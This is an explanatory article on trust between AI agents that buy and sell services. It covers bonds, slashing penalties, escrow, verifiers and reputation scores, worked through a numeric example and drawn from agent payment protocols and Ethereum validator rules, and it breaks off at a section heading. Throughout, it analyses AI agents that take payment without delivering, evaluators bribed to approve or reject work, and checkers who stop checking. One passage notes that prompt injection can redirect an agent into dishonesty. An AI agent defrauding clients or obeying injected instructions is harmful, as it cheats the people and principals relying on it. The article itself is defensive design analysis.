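# Deposits, penalties and reputation scores as a basis for trust between AI agents

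## Why agents that cannot rely on law or acquaintance fail to trade

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works through a task in many steps and can operate tools such as a web browser or a payment wallet. Some agents now buy services from other agents, such as a search, a translation or an hour of computing. The agent that pays is the client, and the agent that does the work is the provider. Each acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. If the two principals have a contract, or at least know each other, the deal differs little from ordinary business between firms. The harder case is a deal between agents that have never met, with no person reviewing it and no known owner to sue.

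Designers of agent markets have proposed three substitutes for law and acquaintance. A provider can deposit a bond (also called a stake), money that it loses if it breaks its promise. A market's rules can penalize a breach, chiefly by slashing, which means automatically taking all or part of the bond. A reputation ledger, a shared record of past conduct, can provide a reputation score, a number that later partners can check before they pay.

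### One deal, played once

Suppose a client values a job at 150. A provider offers to do it for 100, payable in advance. The work will cost the provider 60 in computing time and data.

| What happens | Client's gain | Provider's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays, provider delivers | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Client pays, provider keeps the money and does nothing | −100 | 100 | 0 |
| Client does not pay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

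Once the client has paid 100, the provider earns 40 if it does the work and 100 if it cheats, because cheating saves the 60 that the work would cost. A client that foresees this expects to lose its 100 and doesn't pay, so the two never trade and forgo a surplus of 90. Honest providers lose business too, because they can only promise to deliver, and a cheat would make the same promise.

Negotiating a different price does not help, because the provider still saves 60 by doing nothing, whether the price is 70 or 140. Having the provider work first does not help either. The client then holds work worth 150 and saves 100 by refusing to pay, and a provider that foresees this will not start. The two could split the job into small pieces, with the client paying for each in turn. This limits what either can lose at any moment, but it depends on repeated dealing and does not help with a job that has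 value only when complete.

A client is rarely certain that a stranger will cheat. Let *p* be the probability that the provider delivers. A client that pays then gains 150*p* − 100 on average, which is positive only if *p* is above two-thirds. For a client that cares only about averages, the threshold is always the price divided by the value. So a market can survive some cheats. But clients who pay readily make cheating more profitable, and nothing in the one-shot deal stops the share of cheats from growing until clients stop paying.

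### What holds people to a bargain

People pay strangers in advance every day and mostly get what they paid for, partly because of the law. If a court would reliably make the provider return the 100 and pay costs, the provider would gain nothing by cheating. But to sue over an agent's cheating, the buyer has to know who is responsible for the agent. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, a measurement of agent payments for the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs, points out that public registries let people declare that they own an agent's address, but most participants don't, and nobody verifies the declarations. Even a known owner may live on another continent, and few people would sue over a few dollars.

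Acquaintance deters fraud because traders who expect to meet again, or who have friends in common, have more to lose than the current deal. A client and an agent it has just picked from a directory have no shared past and no mutual contacts who would hear of a fraud.

A brand similarly deters a company from cheating, since it would be foolish to risk a name built over years for a gain of 60. Some agents have this safeguard. A large software company that openly runs a provider agent puts its brand at risk, so a client can reasonably pay it. A provider with an unknown owner has only an address and a name it chose for itself.

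Conscience is the last of the four and the hardest to judge. Training gives language models dispositions, and a model that reliably refused to defraud anyone would serve the client as well as a person with scruples. But the client cannot easily check which model it is dealing with or what instructions that model has received. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) expect agents in open markets to act for other parties whose objectives are unknown. Hu and Rong (2025) note in *Inter-Agent Trust Models* that an outsider can also redirect a language-model agent by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the agent reads. People are not vulnerable in quite this way, and it means that an agent may act dishonestly even when its principal is honest.

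### How agents find and pay each other

The most prominent common standard for contact between agents is A2A (Agent-to-Agent), which Google introduced in 2025. Each agent publishes an AgentCard, a small file at a standard web address that lists its identity, its skills and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and exchange requests and replies over an encrypted connection. More than 100 technology companies supported A2A by June 2025. Hu and Rong find that it suits organisations that already know who will take part, because they can admit only approved agents and log everything. A2A has no shared reputation system, no bonds and no check that the work is correct, so anyone who runs it among strangers has to add these.

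For payment, the most widely used open standard is x402, named after the web status code 402 "Payment Required". The web's designers set the code aside in the 1990s, and hardly anyone used it until the cryptocurrency company Coinbase revived it in May 2025. According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, the Linux Foundation now looks after the standard. To make a purchase, the client requests a resource, and the server replies with code 402 and a price. The client repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the payment to a blockchain and covers the transaction fee. The server then releases the resource. Hodge found that 99.6% of payments by value were in USDC, a digital token pegged to the US dollar.

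No person approves any of these steps, so there is no place for a confirmation screen or a review queue. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that the facilitator passes money to the seller and never refunds it. This puts an x402 client in much the same position as the client in the running deal.

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies and update in the same order, so that no single operator can quietly rewrite it. Many blockchains are permissionless, meaning that anyone can join and no operator can expel them. A smart contract is a program on such a ledger that holds and pays out money by fixed rules. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) stress in *AgentValve* that either every step of a smart contract transaction takes effect or none does. A contract can therefore take a payment and record the matching obligation in a single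 transaction.

Smart contracts make escrow cheap to offer. In escrow, a third party or a program holds the payment until the client accepts the work or someone settles a dispute. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain-security company, describes ERC-8183, an emerging standard that provides escrow for agents' jobs. In the running example, the client would pay its 100 into the contract instead of to the provider. The provider would earn its 40 if it delivered and would get nothing if it did no work.

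The outcome then depends on the verifier, the party or program that decides whether the provider kept its promise. If the client decides, it can take the work, claim it was bad and recover its 100, for a gain of 150 instead of 50. If the provider decides, the client is no better protected than before. A program can decide some cases, such as whether code passes a set of tests, but it cannot judge as mechanically whether a market report is sound. Tomašev and colleagues want every contract to pair its requirements with a formal method of verification and automatic penalties for breach. They also want contracts to compensate the provider if the client cancels.

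### The scale of agent commerce

Hodge counted 198.9 million x402 settlements on three blockchains between May 2025 and early September 2026, worth only $52.7 million in total, or about 26 cents each on average. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports similar totals from the analysis company Chainalysis, with 87% of payments between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents.

The problem of the running deal matters little for payments that small. A client that loses three cents on a useless search can try another seller. Tomašev and colleagues point out that negotiating and checking a small, routine task can cost more than the task is worth. Trust becomes a serious obstacle with larger jobs, but agents on public payment systems seem to buy few of those so far.

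It is also doubtful how much of this is commerce. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million settlements worth $44.1 million on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase launched, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They traced where the wallets' money came from and where it went. About 21% of the settlements were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money circled within a closed group. Another 64% ran between wallets in the same linked cluster. These could be deliberate padding or a wallet company's internal bookkeeping, but neither would show independent demand. At most $20.3 million of the total could be genuine, and the researchers could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name. Anyone can inflate the count cheaply because facilitators pay the fees, which Ling and colleagues put at about $355,583 for all 136.7 million settlements.

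Bitquery, a blockchain-data company, notes in its own count that a ledger does not record whether an AI is behind a wallet. Payments from an ordinary scheduled script look the same as payments from an agent. To estimate how much of the money came from agents, Hodge first removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents. The estimate may be too low, because Hodge's tests treat a wallet that keeps paying the same price as a script, and many real agents may do the same.

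Counts of registered agents need even more caution. Most refer to ERC-8004, a standard for public agent registries on blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. Zhang and colleagues cite more than 550,000 by 7 October. The tracking service ASPERN showed 941,317 in late October (*Overview*) and 2,358,039 around 1 December (*Rating changes*). Some of the difference may come from counting methods. ASPERN's all-time total for money settled between agents fell from $1.0 million in October to $170,215 in December, and a running total can fall only if the tracker revises its data or its rules.

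Few of these identities seem to belong to a working agent. Xiong and colleagues found that only 3% of registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file with at least one live service address. An analysis on an Ethereum research forum, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, classed about 95% of roughly 34,000 registered agents as inactive. On 30 November 2026, ASPERN probed 2,088 computers that host agents, and 279 answered successfully.

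The gap that matters most for trust is that none of these figures measures how often agents cheat. A payment record shows that money moved, but not whether the provider then did the work.

### Six grounds for trusting a stranger

Hu and Rong sort the ways in which one agent can come to rely on another into six.

| Source of trust | What it rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A signed credential that others can check | A certificate that ties an agent to a web domain |
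| Claim | The agent's description of itself | An A2A AgentCard |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what a program did | A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation ran correctly without exposing its data |
| Stake | Money at risk | A bond that the provider loses on breach |
| Reputation | Feedback from earlier partners | Seller ratings on a shopping site |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what an agent can do | A sandbox, which seals a program off from the rest of a system |

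Deposits count as stake and scores as reputation, while penalties fall under more than one category. Slashing, which takes away some or all of an agent's deposit, belongs to stake, but someone must first establish that the agent broke the agreement. Hu and Rong suggest doing this through software checks, blockchain validators, or arbitration by people or other agents.

In the example deal, a claim gives the client almost no reason to trust the provider, because a cheat can publish the same AgentCard as an honest provider. A brief is more useful because it can tie the provider to a verified identity. Agent Name Service, a standard that joined the Linux Foundation (2026) on 10 November, does this with the domain names and certificates that websites already use. Knowing the provider's identity may let the client rely on a brand or even a court again, but it is little evidence that the work will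 arrive. Proof would solve the problem for a job whose result a machine can check. Constraint caps what the client can lose, but a spending limit of 10 would prevent the deal as well as the loss of 100.

Stake and reputation both influence whether a provider chooses to cheat. A provider that cheats loses staked money now and income later because of its damaged record, which is why Hu and Rong describe reputation as an implicit stake.

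Hu and Rong conclude that no single source of trust is enough. For high-impact actions they would require both proof and stake. They would use reputation to rank candidates, but never as the only test for accepting one. This is a sensible reading of the protocols, but they reach it by comparing designs and do not measure how often each safeguard fails.

### Trust and reputation

Everyday speech runs these two words together, and Tomašev and colleagues separate them. Reputation is the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. Trust is private: it is the threshold that a particular client sets for a particular task. (They also use "trust" for the client's degree of belief that the provider will do the job properly. The two uses fit together if one thinks of the belief as having to clear the threshold.)

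Suppose a ledger shows that a provider delivered 90 of its last 100 jobs, and a client estimates a 90% chance that it will deliver the next one. In the running deal the threshold is two-thirds, so the client pays. If the same provider offers another job at 100 that is worth only 105 to the client, the threshold is about 95%, so the client refuses even though the provider's reputation is the same.

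Clients can also draw different beliefs from the same record. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its history by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A careful client would discount 90 successes of that kind when deciding whether to give the agent a difficult task. A newcomer with no record may still earn a client's trust by posting a bond. A public score cannot include how likely success must be before a client should hire the agent, because whoever computes the score does not know what the next client stands to gain or lose.

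## Deposits: when the threat of losing a bond keeps an agent honest

A bond is money that a provider forfeits if it breaks its promise. It works like the security deposit on an apartment. The New York Fed's *Performance Bonds for Bankers* points out that a renter who could lose the deposit takes care of the apartment, so the landlord has less need to check on it.

Several other payments resemble a deposit but give the provider different incentives. A fee is never returned, however the agent behaves, so it cannot reward honesty. A fine has to be collected after the offence, which is hard when the agent's owner is unknown. In escrow, the money at risk is the client's payment, not the provider's savings. With insurance, the insurer compensates the victim in return for a premium, and the cheat loses nothing unless the insurer can recover the money. Older industries use all of these. *Quantifying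 Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists performance bonds in construction, liability insurance for doctors and lawyers, and escrow for online sellers.

The economic theory of bonds began with Becker and Stigler (1974), who considered in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* how a government could stop the people who enforce its laws from taking bribes. An official weighs the bribe against the chance of getting caught and losing the job, so a higher wage makes bribery less attractive. Higher wages are expensive, but the government can recover the cost by charging officials an entrance fee, according to a wiki summary of the model, *Becker Stigler (1974)* (2016). The fee works much like a bond, because the official pays it at the start and earns the money back, through higher wages, only by keeping the job.

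Dickens, Katz and Lang (1986), in *Are Efficiency Wages Efficient?*, applied the idea to ordinary employees. If shirking is worth *v* to a worker and the firm detects it with probability *p*, a bond of *v*/*p* removes the temptation. Monitoring costs money and a larger bond costs the firm nothing, so in theory a firm should demand enormous bonds and hardly monitor at all. Because real firms do pay for supervisors and auditors, the three economists concluded that something must limit the size of bonds. They suggested that workers lack the capital or that a firm holding a large bond would be tempted to invent an offence, and both problems also arise with software agents.

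### How large the bond must be

In the running deal, the client prepays 100 for work that costs the provider 60. Suppose the provider also posts a bond *B*. If it cheats, the verifier catches it with probability *p* and takes the bond. If it works honestly, the verifier takes the bond by mistake with probability *q*. Assume for now that a cheat keeps the 100 even when caught. On average:

- an honest provider earns 40 − *qB*
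- a cheat earns 100 − *pB*

Honesty pays at least as well when 40 − *qB* ≥ 100 − *pB*, which rearranges to

(*p* − *q*)*B* ≥ 60.

The right-hand side is the gain from cheating. The left-hand side depends on how much more often cheats lose the bond than honest providers do. If the verifier takes both groups' bonds equally often, no bond, however large, deters cheating.

The provider must also be willing to take the job, so 40 − *qB* cannot be negative. The table gives the smallest bond that deters cheating and what an honest provider is left with at that bond.

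| Chance a cheat loses the bond (*p*) | Chance an honest agent loses it (*q*) | Smallest bond | Expected loss from mistakes | Honest profit left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 80 | 4 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1,200 | 60 | −20 |

With a good verifier, a bond of 80 is enough and costs an honest provider 4 on average. The poor verifier in the last row requires a bond of 1,200, which gives an honest provider an expected loss of 60, more than its profit of 40. A smaller bond would make cheating more profitable than honest work, and a larger one would increase the loss, so no bond works at a price of 100. For a bond to work at this price, the verifier must catch cheats at least 2.5 times as often as it punishes honest providers, where 2.5 is the price divided by the honest profit.

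A higher price can make some of these deals worthwhile for the provider. Cheating saves 60 at any price, so the bond stays the same while the profit from honest work grows. In the last row, the provider breaks even at a price of 120, which leaves the client a gain of 30. Dickens and colleagues similarly argue that workers who care only about their average outcome will accept the risk of a mistaken forfeiture if their pay rises by the expected loss. But the provider would have to lock up 1,200 for a job worth 150, and a small operator may well refuse a one-in-twenty chance of losing the whole bond.

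Some systems take only part of the bond. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of autonomous agents, assumes that the system detects cheating with probability 0.805 and then slashes a third of the stake. An agent must therefore lock about 3.8 times what it could gain by cheating, or about 226 in the running deal. The multiple varies with the detection probability, from 3.35 under the design's optimistic assumption to 4.81 under its pessimistic one. Partial slashing mainly ties up more capital. It does not reduce what honest agents lose to mistakes on average, because each mistake takes a smaller share of a proportionally larger bond.

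Large bonds can work with little monitoring if they are taken only when the evidence is conclusive. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, argue that if a firm has some chance, however small, of catching shirkers without ever accusing the innocent, it can rely on that chance and raise the bond. For an agent, conclusive evidence might be a missed deadline recorded on the blockchain. This does nothing about breaches that leave no such evidence, like a badly researched report. How to prove those breaches is covered in the discussion of penalties.

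### The cost of locked capital

A bond costs something even if the agent never loses it, because the money could have earned a return elsewhere. Suppose that return is 1% a month, and that the bond stays locked for a month after each job so that defects have time to surface. A bond of 80 then costs 0.80, which is small next to a profit of 36, while a bond of 1,200 costs 12. Releasing the money sooner reduces this cost, but the verifier will then miss defects that take longer to appear, which lowers *p* and raises the bond needed.

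If cheats and honest providers have their money locked up for equally long, the cost of locking it up makes the job less profitable but doesn't affect whether cheating is more profitable than honesty. Over many jobs it does, because an honest agent pays this cost every period, while a cheat loses its bond once and leaves. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent that must keep a stake in proportion to the money it handles. In their baseline, a cheat can take 70% of that money, an honest agent earns a 6% fee, and re-entering the market after a fraud costs 5% of the largest amount an agent can handle. If only one period's income is compared, the stake needed to keep the agent honest is about 59% of the money it handles when capital costs nothing, and about 62% when capital costs 5% per period.

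Over many periods, an agent's incentives depend on its discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to next period's income relative to this period's. With a discount factor of 0.9, paying a cost forever is like paying ten times that cost today. So if locking one unit of stake costs more than a tenth of a unit per period, losing the stake is cheaper than keeping it. Gatta and colleagues find that in such conditions a larger stake can make fraud *more* tempting for an agent with a lot of business. They also prove that raising the stake never turns an honest agent into a cheat, but the proof assumes that reputation hardly changes from one period to the next and that the cost per unit of stake stays below the fee per unit of business. They call cases beyond this cost limit "over-staking" and leave them to later work.

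The best bond for a provider to post is the smallest one that deters cheating. A larger deposit raises costs for honest agents without deterring any more cheating.

### Shared bonds, falling tokens and empty wallets

The calculation so far assumes one deal, one bond and a stable currency.

Suppose the same 80 backs ten deals at once. The provider can cheat on all ten, keep 1,000 and lose at most 80, while honest work would earn it 400. Even two deals are too many, since cheating on both saves the provider 120, more than the 80 it could lose. One remedy is to reserve a separate part of the deposit for each open deal and refuse new deals when none is left. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) rightly caps the total penalties across all of an agent's open contracts. However, the cap depends on how well the agent does in robustness tests, not on how much it has deposited, so the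 cap alone does not ensure that the agent can pay. Also, a smart contract can reserve money only for deals registered with it. If clients on two markets rely on the same deposit, the first successful claim may leave nothing for the others.

Many blockchain markets take bonds in a token whose price moves. If the provider posts 80 worth of tokens and the price halves during the job, the bond is worth 40. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.05, its deterrent effect falls from 60 to 30, and a provider that meant to deliver when it signed now gains by cheating. The market could ask for 160 at the start, so that the bond would still be worth 80 if the price halved, or it could demand more tokens whenever the price drops, as financial exchanges do with traders. It could also require a stablecoin, a token pegged to the dollar. Gatta and colleagues note that stablecoins are costly to lock because their owners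 could otherwise lend or trade them, and they suggest illiquid tokens as a cheaper stake. Neither choice is clearly better, because an agent with little other use for a token may not mind losing it much.

An agent with no capital cannot post a bond. It could build one up by leaving its profit of 40 on deposit after each of its first two jobs, much as employees accept low pay early in a career in return for more later, but this leaves the first job unprotected. A sponsor could post the money instead, as surety companies do for builders, but the sponsor then needs its own reasons to trust the agent. Dickens and colleagues doubt that poverty explains why employers so rarely ask for bonds, since most workers have some savings and firms could at least accept those as a bond. A newly created agent, unlike most workers, may have no savings.

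Someone also has to decide where a forfeited bond goes. Paying it to the client compensates the victim, but it also gives a client who received good work a reason to invent a breach and claim the 80. Destroying the money deters the provider equally well and removes that reward, but it still leaves the client with power over the provider. In 1989 Dickens and colleagues considered giving forfeited bonds to charity and observed that an employer could still threaten forfeiture to extract harder work or lower pay. In the running deal, a client that can have the bond destroyed could demand a refund of 50, and the provider would lose less by paying it than by forfeiting 80.

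They attribute the rarity of large bonds mostly to legal and social limits. American and English courts refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that exceeds the harm done, and workers resent harsh terms and work less well under them. These limits apply somewhat differently to AI agents. A smart contract can collect the bond without a court, and a program has no morale to damage, although its principal may still refuse the terms.

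### Escrow and the client's temptation

Escrow can do the work of a bond without any capital from the provider. Suppose an independent verifier holds the client's 100 and refunds it on finding a breach. A provider that cheats and gets caught now loses the price as well as any bond, so the condition becomes

(*p* − *q*)(*B* + 100) ≥ 60.

The escrowed price counts as a bond of 100. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.05, the left-hand side is 75 even when *B* is zero, so the provider does not need to deposit anything.

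This depends on the verifier being independent. If the client judges the work, it can keep good work and still reclaim its 100, so escrow alone only moves the temptation to cheat from the provider to the client.

Escrow also protects only the money held in it. Hua and colleagues separate jobs in which the client risks just the fee from jobs in which the agent handles the client's own funds. In their example, an agent charges $2 to convert a client's $10 into Canadian dollars. Holding the $2 in escrow does not protect the $10, so they have the agent post collateral and an underwriter take on the risk for a premium.

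One response to the client's temptation is to make both sides deposit money. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) describes a simple version for goods whose delivery a program cannot check. Each side deposits twice the price, so for a price of 100, each deposits 200. When the client confirms delivery, it withdraws 100 and the provider withdraws 300, its deposit plus the payment. A client that stays silent forfeits its 100, which gives it a reason to confirm, but its silence also costs the provider 300. This allows griefing, which means accepting a loss to make another party lose more, and gives the client leverage to demand a discount.

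### The dual-deposit contract, move by move

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma*, designed a contract that can determine which side is lying, at least for some goods. The contract uses a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file does.

1. The provider publishes a smart contract with the price, the file's hash and a job number, and adds its own deposit.
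2. The client pays the price and a deposit into the contract. Until then the provider can be allowed to cancel.
3. The provider sends the file directly to the client, encrypted and marked with its own key and the job number.
4. The client decrypts the file, computes its hash and compares it with the published one. It then either accepts or complains, and a complaint must include the message it received.
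5. If the client accepts, the provider gets the price and both sides get their deposits back. If the client complains, the contract checks the job number and hash itself. On a mismatch the provider loses its deposit and the client gets everything back. On a match the client loses its deposit and the provider gets the price.

The contract uses part of a forfeited deposit to pay for the check and destroys the rest. If the client submits something unreadable, the contract cannot determine which side produced it, so it destroys both deposits and the payment. If the client never responds, all the money stays locked permanently.

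With deposits of 20 each, the running example gives these results. They leave out the provider's cost of 60, because the file must exist before anyone can publish its hash.

| Provider sends | Client's response | Provider | Client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right file | Accepts | +100 | +50 |
| Right file | Complains and forwards it | +100 | +30 |
| Right file | Submits garbage or stays silent | −20 | +30 |
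| Wrong file | Complains and forwards it | −20 | 0 |
| Unreadable garbage | Complains | −20 | −120 |

A client that receives the right file does best to accept it, and a provider that expects this does better by sending the right file than a wrong one. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari conclude that with any deposit above zero, honesty on both sides is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither could gain by changing its move at any stage.

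The last row raises a doubt about that proof. A client that receives garbage loses 120 by complaining, but would lose only 100 by accepting, because it would recover its deposit. A purely selfish client would therefore accept, and the provider would collect 100 for nothing. The analysis leaves accepting garbage out of its list of client moves. It also sets aside spite, although a client willing to lose 20 can make an honest provider lose 120.

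The larger restriction is that both sides must know the hash, or fingerprint, of the correct file in advance. The scheme therefore suits the sale of an existing dataset but not a report that nobody has written yet. Even for a dataset, the hash shows only that the client got the promised file, not that the file is any good. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari say that without independent checking, the problem becomes much harder and may be impossible to solve without a trusted third party. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) notes that the scheme works only for digital goods.

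### Who releases the money under ERC-8183

Most agent jobs are commissions, so a practical standard has to let someone judge the work. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposed such a standard in February 2026 and was still a draft in late November. The client creates a job, sets an expiry time and names an evaluator, the standard's term for the verifier. Once the parties agree on a price, the client pays it into the contract. The provider does the work and submits a reference to it, such as a hash. After that, only the evaluator can release the money to the provider or reject the work, and a rejection refunds the client.

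The client may name itself as evaluator, which leaves it free to reject good work. A separate evaluator protects the provider only if it acts before the job expires. After that, anyone can trigger a full refund to the client, even if the provider has submitted good work.

The standard requires no bond from the provider and has no appeal stage. Its sample contract can pay the evaluator a fee, but only for approving a job. At a fee of 5%, an evaluator in the running deal would earn 5 by approving the work and nothing by rejecting it, which biases it towards the provider. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject as it likes, and recommend reputation or staking for valuable jobs. Developers can add a bond through hooks, optional programs that run before or after most steps. The refund at expiry does not trigger hooks, so developers would need a separate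 way to collect a bond from a provider that never delivers.

In the public discussion of *ERC-8183*, one critic objected that it is ordinary escrow with nothing specific to agents. A developer who had run a similar system since December 2025 reported that the evaluator was the difficult part, especially for subjective work such as research. Another participant proposed having evaluators post bonds too and assigning them to jobs by weighted random draw, so that clients cannot choose a friendly one.

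The bond condition gives a rough size for the evaluator's deposit. A provider that has done nothing would pay an evaluator almost 100 for an approval, and a client would pay almost as much to have good work rejected. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.05, the evaluator's bond would have to be about 133, which is more than the price of the job. Someone else would also have to judge whether the evaluator had been honest.

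## Penalties: how a breach is proved and how innocent agents get punished

The bond condition requires a bond of at least 60 / (*p* − *q*) for the running deal, where *p* is the chance that a cheat loses the bond and *q* is the chance that an honest provider does. A market can raise its bonds at any time, but it can improve *p* and *q* only with better evidence, and the evidence available depends on what the provider promised. Some breaches leave a proof that anyone can check instantly, some show up only if somebody repeats the work, and others, such as a poor market report, are a matter of judgement.

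### Offences that prove themselves

Ethereum, the blockchain on which most agent standards run, has the best-known system of automatic penalties. Its validators are computers that each put down a deposit, usually 32 ether (ETH), to propose new blocks of transactions and vote on them. *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a guide on Ethereum's website, lists three slashable offences: signing two different blocks for the same slot, voting for two candidates for the same block, and casting a vote that "surrounds" an earlier one, which amounts to rewriting history. The evidence is always a pair of contradictory signed messages. Only someone with the validator's key could have signed them, so nobody has to investigate. Another validator includes the pair in a block, and the network slashes the offender.

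The offender pays in stages. Ethereum's specification sets the initial penalty at 1/4,096 of the balance, or about 0.008 ETH for a validator with 32. The validator then spends 36 days leaving the network and loses a little more each day. On day 18 it pays a correlation penalty, which eth2book.info's *Part 2* gives as

min(*B*, 3*SB*/*T*),

where *B* is the validator's balance, *S* is the combined balance of all validators slashed within 18 days either side, and *T* is the total stake on the network. If validators with 1% of all stake offend together, each loses another 3% of its balance. If a third of the stake offends, each loses everything. A lone offender pays next to nothing at this stage.

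This leniency makes sense because most offenders mean no harm. Benjamin Edgington, who writes eth2book.info, knows of only one slashing that followed a deliberate attack. All the others he could trace happened because an operator ran the same keys on two machines, perhaps to avoid downtime. The same mistake cost 39 validators part of their deposits on 10 September 2025. SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) reports that the staking company Ankr accidentally started a second copy of them during maintenance. The network had slashed another validator about 90 minutes earlier for two conflicting votes. SSV Labs, whose software ran that validator, found only one of the two signatures in its logs and concluded that the other came from outside its system.

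The evidence in these cases was conclusive, but *q* was still above zero because an honest operator can break a rule by accident. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* (mike and barnabé, 2023) proposed reducing the initial penalty for Ethereum validators with large balances. The penalty was then 1/32 of a validator's balance, and Ethereum has since cut it to 1/4,096. Edgington would abolish it because he thinks it has only punished small operators for setting up their machines badly.

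An agent market can copy Ethereum's evidence rules, for example by slashing a provider that signs two contradictory receipts. Ethereum's scale of penalties is less suitable, because one misbehaving validator can do little damage alone, whereas one provider can take a client's 100 without accomplices. The correlation penalty could also be far too harsh where many providers run the same model. A bug in that model might make them all break a promise on the same day, and they would lose as much as if they had conspired.

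### Work that others can run again

Most bad work does not contradict itself, but if a provider promised to run a particular model on given inputs, another computer can repeat the run and compare results. Repeating every job would roughly double the cost, so designers use optimistic verification, in which the market accepts a result by default and someone repeats the work only if a challenger objects within a set period. Tomašev and colleagues propose this for agent contracts. Under their proposal, a client that objects must post a bond matching the provider's, and a panel of human experts or AI agents settles the dispute if software cannot.

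Repeating a long computation on a blockchain is impractical because many computers would have to run it. *Game of Coding* (2026) describes the usual shortcut. The two sides divide the computation into small steps and search for the first step on which they disagree, and the blockchain runs only that step. If each round halves the number of steps left to search, finding the disputed step among a million takes about 20 rounds.

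A breach is harder to prove with language models because two honest runs may disagree. Graphics processors (GPUs) may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding and can eventually change a word. *EigenAI* (Ribeiro Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), a design from Eigen Labs, removes this variation by fixing the GPU type, the software versions and the random seed. The provider publishes an encrypted copy of the request and answer, with a signed receipt. If someone challenges the answer, a committee of bonded verifiers repeats the run and compares the outputs byte by byte. The provider loses its stake unless at least two-thirds of the committee finds a match.

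Outputs matched in all 10,000 test runs on two machines with H100 processors, but never matched between an H100 and the older A100. An honest provider that used the wrong processor would therefore look like a cheat. Faulty memory chips also altered some outputs during testing, until Ribeiro Alves and colleagues required error-correcting memory. The scheme further assumes that verifiers with two-thirds of the stake are honest.

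*TAO* (2025) instead tolerates small numerical differences, which lets some fraud through and may still flag some honest work. In one of its examples, challenges and random audits together cover 5% of jobs and miss 0.1% of the fraud in them, so they catch a cheat 4.995% of the time. The running deal would then need a bond of about 1,200 even if honest providers never lost theirs. At a price of 100, no bond would work if honest providers lost theirs more than 2% of the time. Checking 10% of jobs would halve the bond to about 600.

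Challenges also take time and expose data. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) puts the usual waiting period at seven days and warns that a challenger needs the full record of the run, including the user's prompts. EigenAI decrypts disputed records only inside secure hardware, which protects the prompts but requires everyone to trust the hardware.

Even a perfect re-run proves only that the provider ran the model it declared. The model may still have produced a useless report.

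### Why checkers stop checking

Optimistic verification fails if nobody challenges inflated claims. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) simulates a system called Recourse, in which operators post bonds to pay for damage that their agents cause and cannot fully undo, such as deleted database rows. When claims were inflated and no one challenged them, losses were about five times as high as in the cooperative case.

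When fraud is rare, checking for it loses money, a problem specialists call the verifier's dilemma. Suppose an inspection costs 5 and always finds fraud, and a checker that finds it receives half of an 80 bond. Checking then pays only if more than one job in eight is fraudulent. If every provider is honest, checkers lose 5 on each inspection and stop inspecting, which makes cheating profitable again. The two sides settle where providers cheat on one job in eight and checkers inspect three jobs in four. Giving the checker the whole bond would reduce fraud to one job in sixteen, but not to zero, because checkers earn nothing without fraud.

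A checker that suspects fraud also has to decide whether to risk money on a challenge. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a challenger that wins the other side's bond *b* if it is right and loses its own bond, γ*b*, if it is wrong. With an inspection cost *c*, challenging is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds

(γ + *c*/*b*) / (1 + γ).

If the bonds are equal and inspection costs almost nothing, the threshold is 50%. If the challenger's bond is only a quarter of the other side's, the threshold falls to 20%, but frivolous challenges also become cheaper.

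The alternative is to reward checkers for paying attention, whether or not they find fraud. *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes random tests of whether validators are paying attention. EigenAI would use part of its fees to reward "light audits", in which a few randomly chosen verifiers repeat a job but cannot slash. To discourage verifiers from approving work without checking it, *VeriLLM* (2025) makes them commit to a fingerprint of their own result before they learn which parts they will have to reveal. The checks also look the same as ordinary jobs, so a verifier cannot tell when to make an effort. All of these schemes add overhead to honest deals as well as dishonest ones.

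Ethereum relies on unpaid volunteers to search for offences. Edgington explains that the protocol offers finders no separate reward because the validator proposing the next block could copy a finder's report and take the reward. One volunteer is enough, and comparing public signatures takes little work. A volunteer is less likely to repeat a stranger's 100-unit research job, and Bindschaedler and colleagues expect small or obscure jobs to remain exposed until there is a market for paid watchers.

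### Insurance against broken rules

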